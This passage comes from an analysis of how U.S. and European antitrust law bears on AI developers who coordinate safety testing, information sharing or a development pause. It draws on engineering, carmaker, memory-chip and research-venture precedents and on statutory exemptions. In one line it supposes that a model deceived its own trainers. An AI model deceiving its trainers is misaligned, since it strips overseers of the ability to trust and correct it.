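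The exclusions apply to activities, so the developers would keep protection for their testing even if they signed the other two clauses. But customers who sued over a delayed model could still claim treble damages, and they could use a single contract to argue that the companies had tested together in order to slow down together. Developers that wanted to do both would be safer keeping the testing agreement separate, though a judge could still consider the two agreements together.

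### Safety as a defence

The developers would want to argue that they had slowed down to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a defence of that kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Its members could not give a prospective client prices to compare until the client had chosen an engineer, and had to withdraw if the client insisted.

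The trial judge never examined whether bidding led to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court held that this did not matter, because Congress decides whether competition is good for the public and had already done so in the Sherman Act. The Court called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if companies make them badly.

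Suppose a six-month pause costs customers $600 million and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand. The expected benefit is $1 billion, so the pause is worthwhile on those figures. A judge who followed *Professional Engineers* would count the $600 million against the developers and ignore the $1 billion.

The Court also upheld an order forbidding the society to issue any official opinion that competitive bidding is unethical. An AI industry group could face a similar order if it declared rapid releases unethical and its members then slowed down.

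The opinion leaves individual companies free to be cautious. The Court accepted that a buyer may reasonably care more about safety than price, and that an engineer may decide alone not to discuss fees until the job is clear. It said antitrust law does not apply to such individual decisions. An AI developer could therefore adopt both the release ban and the training cap as its own policy, provided it had not agreed on them with its rivals.

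### Whether catastrophic risk is different

Felstead thinks there may be merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who take no part in any sale. An engineer's client has a reason to weigh a low fee against the risk of a bad building, but a company that buys access to an AI model has little reason to worry that a stranger will use the same model to start an epidemic. So competition for customers will not produce enough caution, even if the customers are well informed.

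The economic reasoning is sound, but it does not distinguish *Professional Engineers* very well. An unsafe bridge also endangers people who never hired an engineer, and the Court expressly mentioned harm to "the public at large". A greater danger strengthens the case for an exception, but it does not change the Court's view that Congress must make it.

A better distinction is that one AI developer's restraint may achieve nothing. An engineer who refuses to cut corners at least protects the people who use that building, while an AI developer that stops alone protects few people if its rivals build the same dangerous model. The Court could point the engineers to individual caution instead of an agreement, but that alternative may not work for AI.

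Critics have two good replies to the argument that developers need an agreement because none of them can slow down alone. First, members of a cartel commonly say that none of them can behave well alone, and a judge has no reliable way to tell when this is true. Second, developers that do need everyone to stop can ask for a law, though this reply is weaker if the danger comes before the law is passed.

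Developers could also defend a pause on competitive grounds. If a disaster led governments to shut the industry down, customers would have no product, so a short pause now might mean more AI in the long run. This argument is the most likely to interest a judge, because it asks for no exception to antitrust law. But the developers would have to prove, with no past cases to measure, that a disaster was likely enough and that the pause would do enough to prevent it. The appeals court in the NCAA case also rejected the argument that "competition will destroy the market" as inconsistent with the Sherman Act.

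A related argument is that customers cannot judge for themselves whether a model is safe. That is a good reason for companies to agree on a test and publish the results so that customers can choose, but it does not justify stopping customers from buying a model that failed.

Lower courts have to follow *Professional Engineers*, so developers that wanted an exception would probably have to persuade the Supreme Court to limit that decision. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel thought the enforcement agencies also lacked the expertise to weigh competition against other social benefits. A court might still be lenient with a short pause that followed an alarming test result, particularly if an outsider had run the test.

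### Carmakers that held back cleaner technology

Enforcers on both sides of the Atlantic have accused carmakers of using technical cooperation to hold a technology back.

The American case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, concerned devices to reduce smog. Carmakers had licensed pollution-control patents to one another under a 1955 agreement. The government charged General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under section 1 with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices, and in buying patents from outsiders. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports the government's claim that the carmakers finally acted only because companies outside the industry had developed similar equipment. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution.

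A grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The government then brought a civil suit, which the carmakers settled in 1969, without admitting anything, through a consent decree (a court order that both sides accept). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree stopped them from sharing confidential information on their emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators.

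The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California revised the decree in 1982. Its *Modified Final Judgment* barred agreements to delay installing pollution controls or to restrain "individual decisions as to installation dates", but expressly allowed otherwise lawful joint research. Under similar terms, the four AI developers could share results and run a common test, but they could not agree to hold back a model.

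The carmakers settled, so no court decided in the government's suit whether they had broken the law, and the case is a weak precedent. It is more useful for showing what can follow a settlement. New York, several other states and a number of local governments tried to join the suit, mostly to claim treble damages. They wanted a trial or an admission of liability, since private plaintiffs can use a final judgment in a government case as evidence but cannot use a consent decree that way. The district court turned them down, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed. But the district court kept the grand jury's evidence available for them to request, and private suits went ahead. AI developers that settled with the government could expect similar suits.

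The European case ended in fines. Diesel cars can inject a fluid called AdBlue to remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust, and a larger tank lets a car use more of it or go longer between refills. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and the distances between refills from June 2009 to October 2014, and exchanged information about how much fluid they assumed their cars would use. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that European law already set minimum standards for these emissions, and that the Commission found the companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond those standards.

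The Commission treated this as a cartel that limited technical development. It found the agreement illegal by its nature, so it did not have to prove that anyone had carried it out. Volkswagen said all the carmakers had in fact built tanks two to three times bigger than those they had discussed, according to PBS's *EU fines German car makers 1 billion over emission collusion*. BMW said the talks had not influenced its products. American law is similar in that the agreement is itself the offence in a criminal case under section 1, although private plaintiffs must still show a loss to win damages.

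The Commission fined Volkswagen €502.3 million and BMW €372.8 million. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021) reports that the whistleblower, Daimler, avoided a fine of about €727 million. The Commission cut all the fines by 20 percent because it had never before treated collusion on technical development as a cartel. AI developers could not count on the same discount now that there is a precedent.

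The Commission's competition department also wrote to the companies about the joint work it did not intend to take action against, and its reasons roughly match the difference between a roadmap and a pause. The carmakers had agreed to develop one type of cleaning system together, but each remained free to develop and sell others. They had written common quality requirements for parts, but these were minimums and any company could demand more. The department accepted their discussions about supplying drivers with AdBlue only so far as the demand forecasts used anonymous, combined data. The letter is not a formal decision, but it suggests that European officials would have tolerated something like the chip roadmap.

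In both car cases, the carmakers allegedly held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers who agreed to a pause would be holding back one that might endanger it. Enforcers would therefore have less reason to bring a case against them, and a jury might be more sympathetic. The developers would still have no defence on this ground, because under *Professional Engineers* American judges cannot consider whether the public is better off without the competition. The car cases are a closer match for an agreement on how much safety is enough, because developers that settled on a common safeguard and promised not to go further would be doing much the same thing the Commission punished.

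### A legal duty to stop

If a law required developers to stop training at a certain point, they could all stop on the same day without an agreement, because each would be independently complying with the law. Felstead considers it clear that pausing to comply with a legal requirement would not violate antitrust law, and calls action by Congress the cleanest solution.

A law would also replace the parts of a pacing agreement that raise the most legal trouble. Officials would set the limit, inspect the companies and punish cheating, so rivals would not have to make promises to each other or examine each other's work. The companies could not quietly renegotiate the limit when it became inconvenient. The same reasoning should apply in Europe, where the ban also concerns coordination between companies. By contrast, an American waiver for a private agreement would not stop the European Commission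 from pursuing it.

Companies could still break antitrust law by agreeing on matters the statute left to them. Suppose Congress capped training runs at 10²⁷ operations, and the four developers privately agreed to stay below half of that. The cap would not protect their private agreement. The German carmakers also worked under emissions rules, and the Commission fined them for agreeing not to compete on cleaning emissions beyond what those rules required. A badly written law could also recreate the problem. If it required developers to stop at whatever threshold the industry chose, competitors would again be setting the limit, and they would need explicit permission from Congress to do so.

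Encouragement from officials is not a legal duty either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and argued that federal officials had known of the purchases and approved them. The Supreme Court held that the companies had no immunity because they had not obtained approval through the process Congress had set. Developers that slowed down together because the White House favored it would face the same problem. The Accord they signed in September is voluntary, so it would not protect a side agreement on pace.

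Felstead wrote in June that action by Congress was the least likely solution in the near term. The law that Amodei outlined in November would require developers to observe speed limits on AI development, and they may lobby for it together.

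## Whether fear of antitrust law holds back useful cooperation

Fear of antitrust law has probably narrowed some joint projects, but there is little evidence that it stopped many. Chipmakers did joint research before Congress protected it, and the number of protected ventures later rose and fell while the law stayed much the same. For AI, the evidence is mostly statements by companies and their supporters, who would benefit from clearer or looser rules. In both industries, a company with a legal reason to avoid working with a rival usually has a commercial reason too.

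### Chipmakers before and after the 1984 Act

Witnesses told Congress before 1984 that lawyers were blocking joint research, although Justice Department officials could not name a venture that the law had prevented. Wright reports that the National Science Foundation's general counsel could identify only 21 ventures purely for research that companies formed from 1977 to 1979. This seemed to support the witnesses, because seven a year is very few for an economy of that size.

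The number of joint ventures does not show why there were so few. Joseph Brodley, a law professor, testified that the difficulty of managing a joint venture discouraged business people more than antitrust law did. Partners with equal votes can deadlock over which research should come first or where to put the laboratory. Some companies also refused to share what they knew. Monsanto would not work on biotechnology with DuPont or Dow, while Advanced Micro Devices, Control Data and RCA each joined several research ventures. These companies all faced the same antitrust law, so the law can't account for the difference between them.

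Chipmakers formed the Semiconductor Research Corporation before the Act, and MCC's members invested even after a plaintiffs' lawyer threatened to sue them. SEMATECH came later and used the Act, but its founders also had the promise of federal money, so its timing can't show whether the law or the money mattered more.

### Counting the ventures that notified the government

The economist Albert Link has kept a database of notified ventures since the 1980s. Link (2021), in *Collaborative R&D and the National Research Joint Venture Database*, counts 1,046 of them from 1985 to 2012, an average of about 37 a year. About half came in a single decade, according to figures from the same database in Science and Engineering Indicators' *Industrial technology alliances registered under National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2006):

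| Year | All new ventures | Computers and electronics, including chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 63 | 3 |
| 1995 | 115 | 11 |
| 1996 | 97 | 10 |
| 1997 | 45 | 1 |
| 1998 | 31 | 7 |
| 1999 | 50 | 0 |
| 2000 | 45 | 4 |
| 2001 | 26 | 0 |
| 2002 | 30 | 11 |
| 2003 | 22 | 8 |

Electronics companies started only 55 of the 524 ventures, although the Act might seem to matter most to them. Makers of electrical equipment started 101, and makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment started 85.

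New filings under the Act fell by almost three quarters between 1995 and 1998, although the protection it offered did not change. To look for the cause, Link, Paton and Siegel (2001) studied monthly filings from March 1985 to December 1998 in *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity*. They found that companies filed more when America's trade balance in advanced technology was weaker, which suggests that American rivals cooperated when foreign competitors were gaining on them. American companies were doing better by the late 1990s, as their share of world high-technology markets rose from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998.

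The researchers also found that this pattern changed in December 1991, after which filings responded about eleven times as strongly to the trade balance. They attribute the change to the Advanced Technology Program, a Commerce Department program that subsidized industrial research, including joint ventures, and made its first awards in March 1991. Its budget fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998, while filings were also falling.

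Link and colleagues considered two legal explanations. Companies might have sought protection after Bill Clinton's election in November 1992, because Democrats had usually enforced antitrust law more strictly, or after Congress extended the Act to production in 1993. Both events came after the break. This is moderate evidence that money and foreign competition drove filings more than legal fear did. It is not stronger because the researchers inferred the program's role largely from dates, and filings kept rising for two years after the 1993 extension.

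The counts are a poor measure of how much cooperation the Act caused, since a rise in filings may only mean that companies reported work they would have done anyway. Link and colleagues left January and February 1985 out of their analysis because they found 22 notices in February alone, which they took to be a backlog of older projects. Wright counted only 32 ventures through the end of January 1986, and about 15 of those seem to have predated the Act. The two counts are hard to reconcile, though one organization can run several notified projects.

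The counts also leave out companies that cooperate without filing, whether to protect their secrets or because they see no need. The chip industry's roadmap, for example, would not appear in the table. SEMATECH, despite its size, counts the same as two firms sharing a test bench. The government's processing also affected the numbers, since 24 notices appeared in December 1995 after the office that handled them had reorganized. A direct count of the published notices would overstate the number of new ventures, because the Department of Justice also publishes changes in a venture's membership and notices from standards bodies.

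A better approach is to ask the companies. Link surveyed 117 of the ventures in his database and compared the patents from projects that companies said would have gone ahead without the Act with those from projects that would not. The comparison implies that some projects happened because of the Act. But the sample covers only about one venture in nine, and the survey relies on companies to judge, often years later, what they would have done under a different law.

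### The missing court cases

If antitrust suits were a serious danger to joint research, some should have reached the courts. Dougherty (1999), in *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures*, searched for decisions that applied the National Cooperative Research Act and found none, fifteen years after Congress had passed it, although more than 400 ventures had notified the government since the start of 1994 alone. Only a handful of judges had mentioned the Act, mostly in passing.

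One of those cases did involve a notified venture. The software company Addamax sued the Open Software Foundation, which several computer makers had set up, and lost on appeal in 1998. The appeals court noted the foundation's registration but said it had "no direct importance" for the issues it had to decide. Registration had not prevented the suit, and the foundation won without needing the limit on damages.

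The lack of cases is hard to interpret. The Act may have discouraged plaintiffs by reducing the damages they could win, or the ventures that filed for its protection may have been harmless. Courts had not condemned joint research before 1984 either, which favors the second explanation. But published decisions do not record threatened suits or private settlements, and a company may value a limit on its damages even if it never has to use it.

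Dougherty thought that lawyers hesitate to rely on a law that judges have not interpreted, and that judges get no chance to interpret it until lawyers rely on it. She still considered the Act safer to rely on than an untested court ruling, because it applies to every company its terms cover. On this view, AI developers might be less reassured by the Act than its text justifies, because their lawyers have no cases to cite.

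### What protected cooperation delivered

Holding back joint research does little harm if the research would have achieved little. The best evidence on ordinary ventures comes from the Advanced Technology Program, which paid half the cost of the joint ventures it chose. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) covers 142 of its ventures, with 397 partner firms, that began between 1991 and 2001. In a 2004 survey, revenue from their new products fell well short of the projects' costs.

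Adams and Link blame rivalry between the partners. Companies that competed for the same customers were willing to do research together but developed their products separately to avoid sharing the revenue. Many lost control of intellectual property to their partners, which led to fewer patents. Adams and Link expect ventures between suppliers and their customers to do better, since both gain when the product succeeds. SEMATECH's move toward developing its suppliers' machines fits that view.

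The results look less bleak when judged against the government's purpose, because the Advanced Technology Program (ATP) chose research that companies would not have paid for themselves because they expected low returns. Some projects had also been running for only about three years when the survey took place. ATP itself gave a more favorable account, crediting its joint ventures with $1.86 billion in product revenue and 133 patent applications. It found that participants joined mainly for their partners' expertise. Over 90 percent of the participants who responded said their venture had little or no chance of forming without the program's money, even though the Act's protection was already available to them.

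The clearest sign of SEMATECH's value is that its members kept paying for it after federal support ended in 1996. Flamm and Wang report that they paid more than before. They also describe a doctoral study by John Horrigan, which looked at how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and built computers or other systems with them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but moved little for Intel, Texas Instruments or Advanced Micro Devices. Some companies outside SEMATECH gained too, so the benefits seem to have spread beyond its members.

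### SEMATECH and its members' research spending

In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow published a study of whether joining SEMATECH made its members spend more or less on research. They considered two reasons for joining. If members wanted to commit one another to research that each would otherwise leave to its rivals, their spending should rise, by up to about 1 percent of sales. If they wanted to avoid duplicating one another's work, their spending should fall.

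Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 firms, six of them SEMATECH members, from 1971 to 1993. In simplified form, their model was:

research share this year = company effect + year effect + *r* × research share last year + *s* × membership

The research share is a company's research spending as a percentage of its sales. The company effect captures lasting differences between firms, and the year effect captures anything that affected the whole industry at once. The number *s* is the immediate change in research share associated with membership. Because spending adjusts gradually, the eventual change is *s* / (1 − *r*).

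Irwin and Klenow estimated *s* at −1.04 when every company counted equally and −1.53 when larger companies counted for more. At −1.53, a member with $1 billion in sales would spend about $15 million less on research in the first year. They estimated *r* at 0.36, so the cut would eventually reach about $24 million a year. They concluded that members had joined to avoid duplicating research, and that the government had no reason to pay for this because companies should be willing to fund such savings themselves.

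Flamm and Wang, using some of the same data, could not reproduce many of the results. They found that the published tables had swapped two sets of estimates and that the figure of −1.04 was a hundred times too large. They also found that 12 of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making chips, and that another 11 made only simple parts such as single transistors.

They then rebuilt the sample, added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. Because the original method can give biased answers when the data cover few years, they also tried a second one, which examines changes from one year to the next and uses older data to predict last year's research share. The results below come from estimates that give larger companies more weight.

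| Sample | Method | Effect of membership (% of sales) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 firms, to 1993 | Original, re-run | −1.53 | 0.52 |
| Chip manufacturers only, to 1993 | Original | −1.52 | 0.54 |
| Chip manufacturers only, to 1993 | Year-to-year changes | −0.13 | 1.07 |
| Chip manufacturers only, to 1998 | Original | −2.25 | 0.69 |
| Chip manufacturers only, to 1998 | Year-to-year changes | −0.71 | 1.23 |

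As a rough rule, an estimate less than two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance. After the corrections, the original method still shows a cut in members' spending, but the second method's estimate is not clearly different from zero. Flamm and Wang thought SEMATECH had probably reduced it somewhat, though they doubted that the model fitted the industry well.

Their larger disagreement with Irwin and Klenow was about what a cut in spending would mean. If fourteen members would each have spent $10 million on the same project but instead do it once together, spending falls from $140 million to $10 million and every member still gets the result. Lower spending can therefore be a sign of success.

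Sharing preliminary work can also increase research spending. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary work before a $40 million project of their own, which would earn $90 million. Alone, each would spend $100 million to earn $90 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $70 million and both go ahead, so total research spending rises from nothing to $140 million. Flamm and Wang used a similar example to argue that spending did not have to fall even if members were only sharing work.

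A fall in research spending is consistent with an efficient laboratory, but also with an agreement to compete less hard. In the economic models that Flamm and Wang review, rivals that set their research budgets together spend less when little of each company's research leaks to the others. The estimates can't distinguish between these explanations. They also measure the effect of joining SEMATECH, so they don't show whether its members would have gone ahead without the Act.

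### The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI case that supporters of legal reform cite most often is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety. The companies tested only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that this was "potentially" because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators, but he does not quote either company saying so. ICLE then cited his article to the antitrust agencies as an example of uncertainty narrowing cooperation. The agencies should not count ICLE's citation as a second piece of evidence, since it relies on Felstead's article.

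Commercial caution would also have led the companies to choose public models, because no company wants a rival to see how strong its next model is. The choice is therefore very weak evidence about whether antitrust concerns or commercial ones were decisive.

The timing is some evidence that fear of antitrust law does not fully explain why AI developers don't cooperate more. The joint tests and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share safety information both came in 2025, soon after the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The companies might have gone further, though, if the guidelines had still been in place.

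Anthropic has asked for clearer rules, saying that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". This is direct evidence that a leading developer was unsure what the law allows. Standards are among the easiest forms of cooperation to defend, so if Anthropic was unsure even about those, its lawyers may have been more cautious than the law requires. But Anthropic did not name a project it had given up in that statement.

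Distillation is a stronger example than joint testing. ICLE cites a Bloomberg story from April 2026, which described how Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using the Forum to help one another detect distillation. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share and said that clearer rules would lead to more cooperation. All three lose money when someone copies their models, so they have a commercial reason to work together. If they still hold back, legal doubt is more likely to be the cause than it is with joint testing. The Forum's head, Chris Meserole, has also testified about such caution. Even so, the companies started sharing without waiting for a new law.

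### Secrecy, rivalry and distrust

Trade secrets would limit cooperation even if Congress repealed the Sherman Act. Anthropic, for example, cut evidence from METR's report on its AI research to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR does not compete with Anthropic, so the company was protecting its lead rather than avoiding antitrust risk. The experience of the subsidized ventures suggests that the fear of helping rivals is reasonable. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* describes the same danger, that rivals in a consortium may do less than their share or quietly take their partners' technology.

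Rivalry also discourages companies from assigning staff to joint testing. An engineer who spends a month testing a competitor's model is not improving her own company's product, and the results may embarrass one of the companies. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under control, said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". A company that neglects its own safety work, as he suggested OpenAI did, is unlikely to do much more of it with a rival just because the law allows it.

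Distrust matters most for agreements to slow down. Another safety researcher who left OpenAI that year wrote that even if one lab wants to develop AI responsibly, "others can still cut corners to catch up". An antitrust exemption would let companies promise not to cut corners, but it would not show them whether their rivals were keeping the promise. Distrust is a smaller obstacle to joint testing, because each company can see whether it has received the results.

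### Evidence that would identify the cause

The most useful evidence would be a record of joint projects that employees proposed and companies turned down. Suppose a developer rejects 15 proposed projects with rivals in a year. Its lawyers object to nine of these on antitrust grounds, but managers would have rejected six of the nine anyway to protect secrets. Antitrust law alone then stopped three projects, though counting all the lawyers' objections would give nine. Legal advice is normally confidential, but companies could publish the totals without revealing the advice.

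Developers could also check whether legal fear is holding them back by using the protection they already have. Two companies that want to test each other's unreleased models can notify the government under the Act, as some consortia have done. If they filed and still exchanged only public models, fear of treble damages would look like a minor cause. If they began sharing unreleased models soon after filing, the case that legal fear had held them back would be much stronger. A favorable business review letter would allow a similar comparison.

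Researchers could compare how readily developers share information on subjects that antitrust law treats differently. The 2015 cybersecurity law exempts certain exchanges about cyber threats, but the law on sharing other safety findings is less clear. If developers readily warn one another about hackers but not about a model that deceived its own trainers, the law may be part of the reason. The comparison is imperfect because a warning about an outside attacker also reveals less about a company's own technology.

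ICLE points out that since July 2023 the European Union has had a safe harbour for joint research by competitors with up to 25 percent of a market, whereas the United States has had no general one since withdrawing its guidelines. If legal certainty matters a great deal, joint research should have grown faster in Europe than in the United States in otherwise similar industries. AI is a poor test case because the leading developers sell in both places and must satisfy both sets of rules.

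To measure the effect of an antitrust exemption for AI, researchers would need to count joint safety projects before the exemption starts, including those that companies never report to the government. If Congress passes an exemption, its supporters will probably point to the number of companies that use it, but some of those companies will be reporting work they had already begun, as the first ventures did in early 1985.

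## Whether an exemption could be kept from sheltering a cartel

Congress knows how to write an exemption that a price-fixing cartel cannot use, by leaving prices, sales and customers outside its protection. This works for joint testing and for warnings about threats, because companies can do both without discussing any of those subjects. It works badly for a pacing agreement, because the companies want protection for the limit on output itself. Congress would then need other safeguards, such as officials at the meetings, and these slow cooperation.

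Critics who expect companies to abuse an exemption can point to the chip industry, where several of the world's largest memory makers fixed prices in the same years that chipmakers were lawfully doing research together.

### The memory-chip cartel

One company's DRAM chips are much like another's, so a computer maker can switch suppliers over a small difference in price. According to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), Samsung conspired with other makers from April 1999 to June 2002 to fix the prices they charged certain customers, including Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway. The European Commission, which later brought its own case, dated the start of the cartel to July 1998.

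The companies discussed and agreed on prices for particular customers, and quoted accordingly. They then exchanged sales figures for those customers to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement. In December 2001 some of them also coordinated their bids in an auction held by Sun Microsystems.

| Company | Year of plea | Criminal fine |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon (Germany) | 2004 | $160 million |
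| Hynix (South Korea) | 2005 | $185 million |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 2005 | $300 million |
| Elpida (Japan) | 2006 | $84 million |
| Micron (United States) | None | None |

The Department of Justice's *Samsung Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006) reports total fines of more than $731 million by that September. Prosecutors had also charged thirteen people. Twelve, who worked for Samsung, Hynix or Infineon, accepted prison terms of four to eight months and fines of $250,000 each. The other, a regional sales manager at Micron, had withheld and altered documents.

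Out-Law News' *Chip maker faces $300 million fine for price fixing* reports that the department began investigating in 2002 because prices had risen sharply in 2001. Micron received a grand jury subpoena in June 2002, the month the charged conspiracy ended. InternetNews' *Samsung Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing* explains that Micron escaped a fine by cooperating under the department's leniency policy, which spares a company that confesses and helps convict the others.

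### Whether joint research helped the cartel

Some of the price fixers had belonged to research consortia. Micron was a founding member of SEMATECH. Hyundai and Siemens, whose chip businesses became Hynix and Infineon, were members of the international consortium in early 1998.

The overlap is weak evidence of a connection, because in an industry with few large companies, the same ones will appear in most of its organizations. Micron had left SEMATECH in 1992, years before the cartel. The Samsung executive who pleaded guilty in 2006 was a vice president of marketing, whereas the consortia mainly brought engineers together. IBM and Hewlett-Packard, two of the cartel's victims, had helped to found SEMATECH, so its meetings would have been an unlikely place to plot against them. The Justice Department's announcements of the Samsung pleas do not mention joint research.

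Two statistical studies give more reason for concern, though they cover many ventures and neither shows that SEMATECH helped anyone fix prices.

Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* uses a change in the Justice Department's leniency policy as a natural experiment. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation had started, and extended the protection to its directors and employees. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartels became riskier because any member could now escape punishment by confessing first, but honest research partners had no reason to behave differently. If companies became less willing to join research ventures after the change, some of those ventures had probably been useful for collusion.

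Sovinsky examined ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 and found that the chance of joining one fell by an average of 41 percent among computer and chip makers, 34 percent in telecommunications and 33 percent in oil refining. A computer maker with a 10 percent chance of joining a particular venture before the change would have had about a 6 percent chance after it.

Estimates of the effect for computer and chip makers range from 21 to 90 percent, so its size is uncertain. Federal money for joint research also shrank in the late 1990s, and Link and colleagues had tied the number of filings partly to that money. Sovinsky allowed for companies' finances and the state of the economy, but the cut in federal money could still explain some of the fall. However, the 1993 extension of the 1984 Act should have encouraged companies to form ventures.

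The economists Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, treat a fall in the market share of a research venture's members as a sign of collusion. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 units, and four of them form a venture. If the research cuts their costs, the four will sell more and take sales from the others. If they use the venture to collude, they will sell less to push up the price. Say they cut their sales to 80 units each and the six outsiders respond by selling 105 each. Total sales fall from 1,000 to 950, and the members' share falls from 40 percent to about 34 percent.

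Duso and colleagues studied ventures that had filed under the 1984 Act and found no significant change in members' market share on average. Members gained share when the partners did not compete with one another, and lost it when large networks of direct rivals worked together. They estimated that the losses began when a network included about 18 percent of a company's direct competitors. That is close to the 15 to 20 percent of a research market that Baxter had called unlikely to do harm, although the two figures measure different things.

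This evidence is more worrying for AI than the memory cartel is, because a safety venture that included all the leading developers would be far above the 18 percent mark. The market-share test also works only if there are outsiders whose sales can rise, so researchers could not use it to detect collusion if every serious competitor had joined.

### Sharing information about cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law without requiring companies to get an official's approval, have an official present, or keep a record of what they tell one another.

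The main safeguard is a list of things the act does not permit, including price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, and exchanging price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition. A company could warn a rival about stolen passwords but could not add the date of its next product launch. The memory makers' exchange of sales figures would not have been protected either.

Since the act's first ten years ended in September 2025, Congress has let the protection lapse and revived it for short periods. The latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

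The dispute over renewing the act has little to do with antitrust. On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years through the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of that bill would do so, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support renewal only with new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, whose past work he regards as a threat to free speech. Trump administration officials want the act renewed without changes.

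After each lapse, companies have only the agencies' policy statement to rely on, as they did before 2015. Exchanges they made while the act was in force stay protected, but their lawyers have to decide whether to stop new ones. An expiry date on an exemption for AI developers would likewise give any determined senator a way to hold up a protection that almost everyone else supports.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

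The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Under section 708, competitors can make a "voluntary agreement" at the government's invitation and then use it as a defense in antitrust cases. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out a procedure much stricter than the ones in the 1984 and 2015 acts:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. The president can hand the remaining work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
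2. That official consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting the companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
3. The companies develop the agreement at meetings that the official or a deputy chairs. The Attorney General and the FTC's chairman attend or send delegates. The *Federal Register* carries a notice at least seven days beforehand, and both agencies receive a verbatim transcript.
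4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also publish a finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose.

After that, a federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The companies have to keep their documents and open them to inspection, and either the Attorney General or the official in charge can end the agreement at any time. It expires after five years unless both renew it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that section 708 has no expiry date, unlike most of the act.

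A company that follows the agreement has a defense against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws. It must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement and that the government authorized and actively supervised the arrangement. It loses the defense if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

In June 2026 President Trump invoked section 708 for munitions makers. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, quotes a senior official who said it would let the companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude". "Collude" was an unfortunate word, since the Attorney General receives a transcript of meetings held under section 708, and price fixers do not usually provide one.

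The Energy Department adopted rules for nuclear energy companies in August 2025. *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) requires participants to keep relevant records for five years, including messages to one another and to others in the industry. Any company can leave by writing to the Energy Secretary. A company can also meet the department alone to hand over information without the usual procedure, if the antitrust agencies get a copy. That last rule would be useful to AI developers, who could show officials an unreleased model without showing it to rivals.

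No one has tested whether section 708 could cover a pause. Its heading still refers to expanding production, and the munitions agreement is meant to produce more weapons. But in 2009 Congress removed wording that tied the agreements to preparedness programs and extra production capacity, leaving only the broader aim of providing for the national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) adds that the act defines national defense to include preparing for and responding to national emergencies. A president could plausibly argue that a model able to help build biological weapons qualifies.

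The companies cannot start the process themselves, however, so they would need a president who wanted them to slow down.

The laws compare as follows:

| | 1984 Act | 2015 cyber act | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Nobody | Nobody | The responsible official and the Attorney General |
| Who attends | Members | Companies | Companies and federal officials |
| What the government receives | Members' names and the venture's aims, if they notify | Nothing | Transcripts and access to records |
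| What companies gain | Rule of reason; single damages if they notify | No violation | A complete defense |
| When it ends | No date | December 11, 2026, unless renewed | Each agreement after five years |

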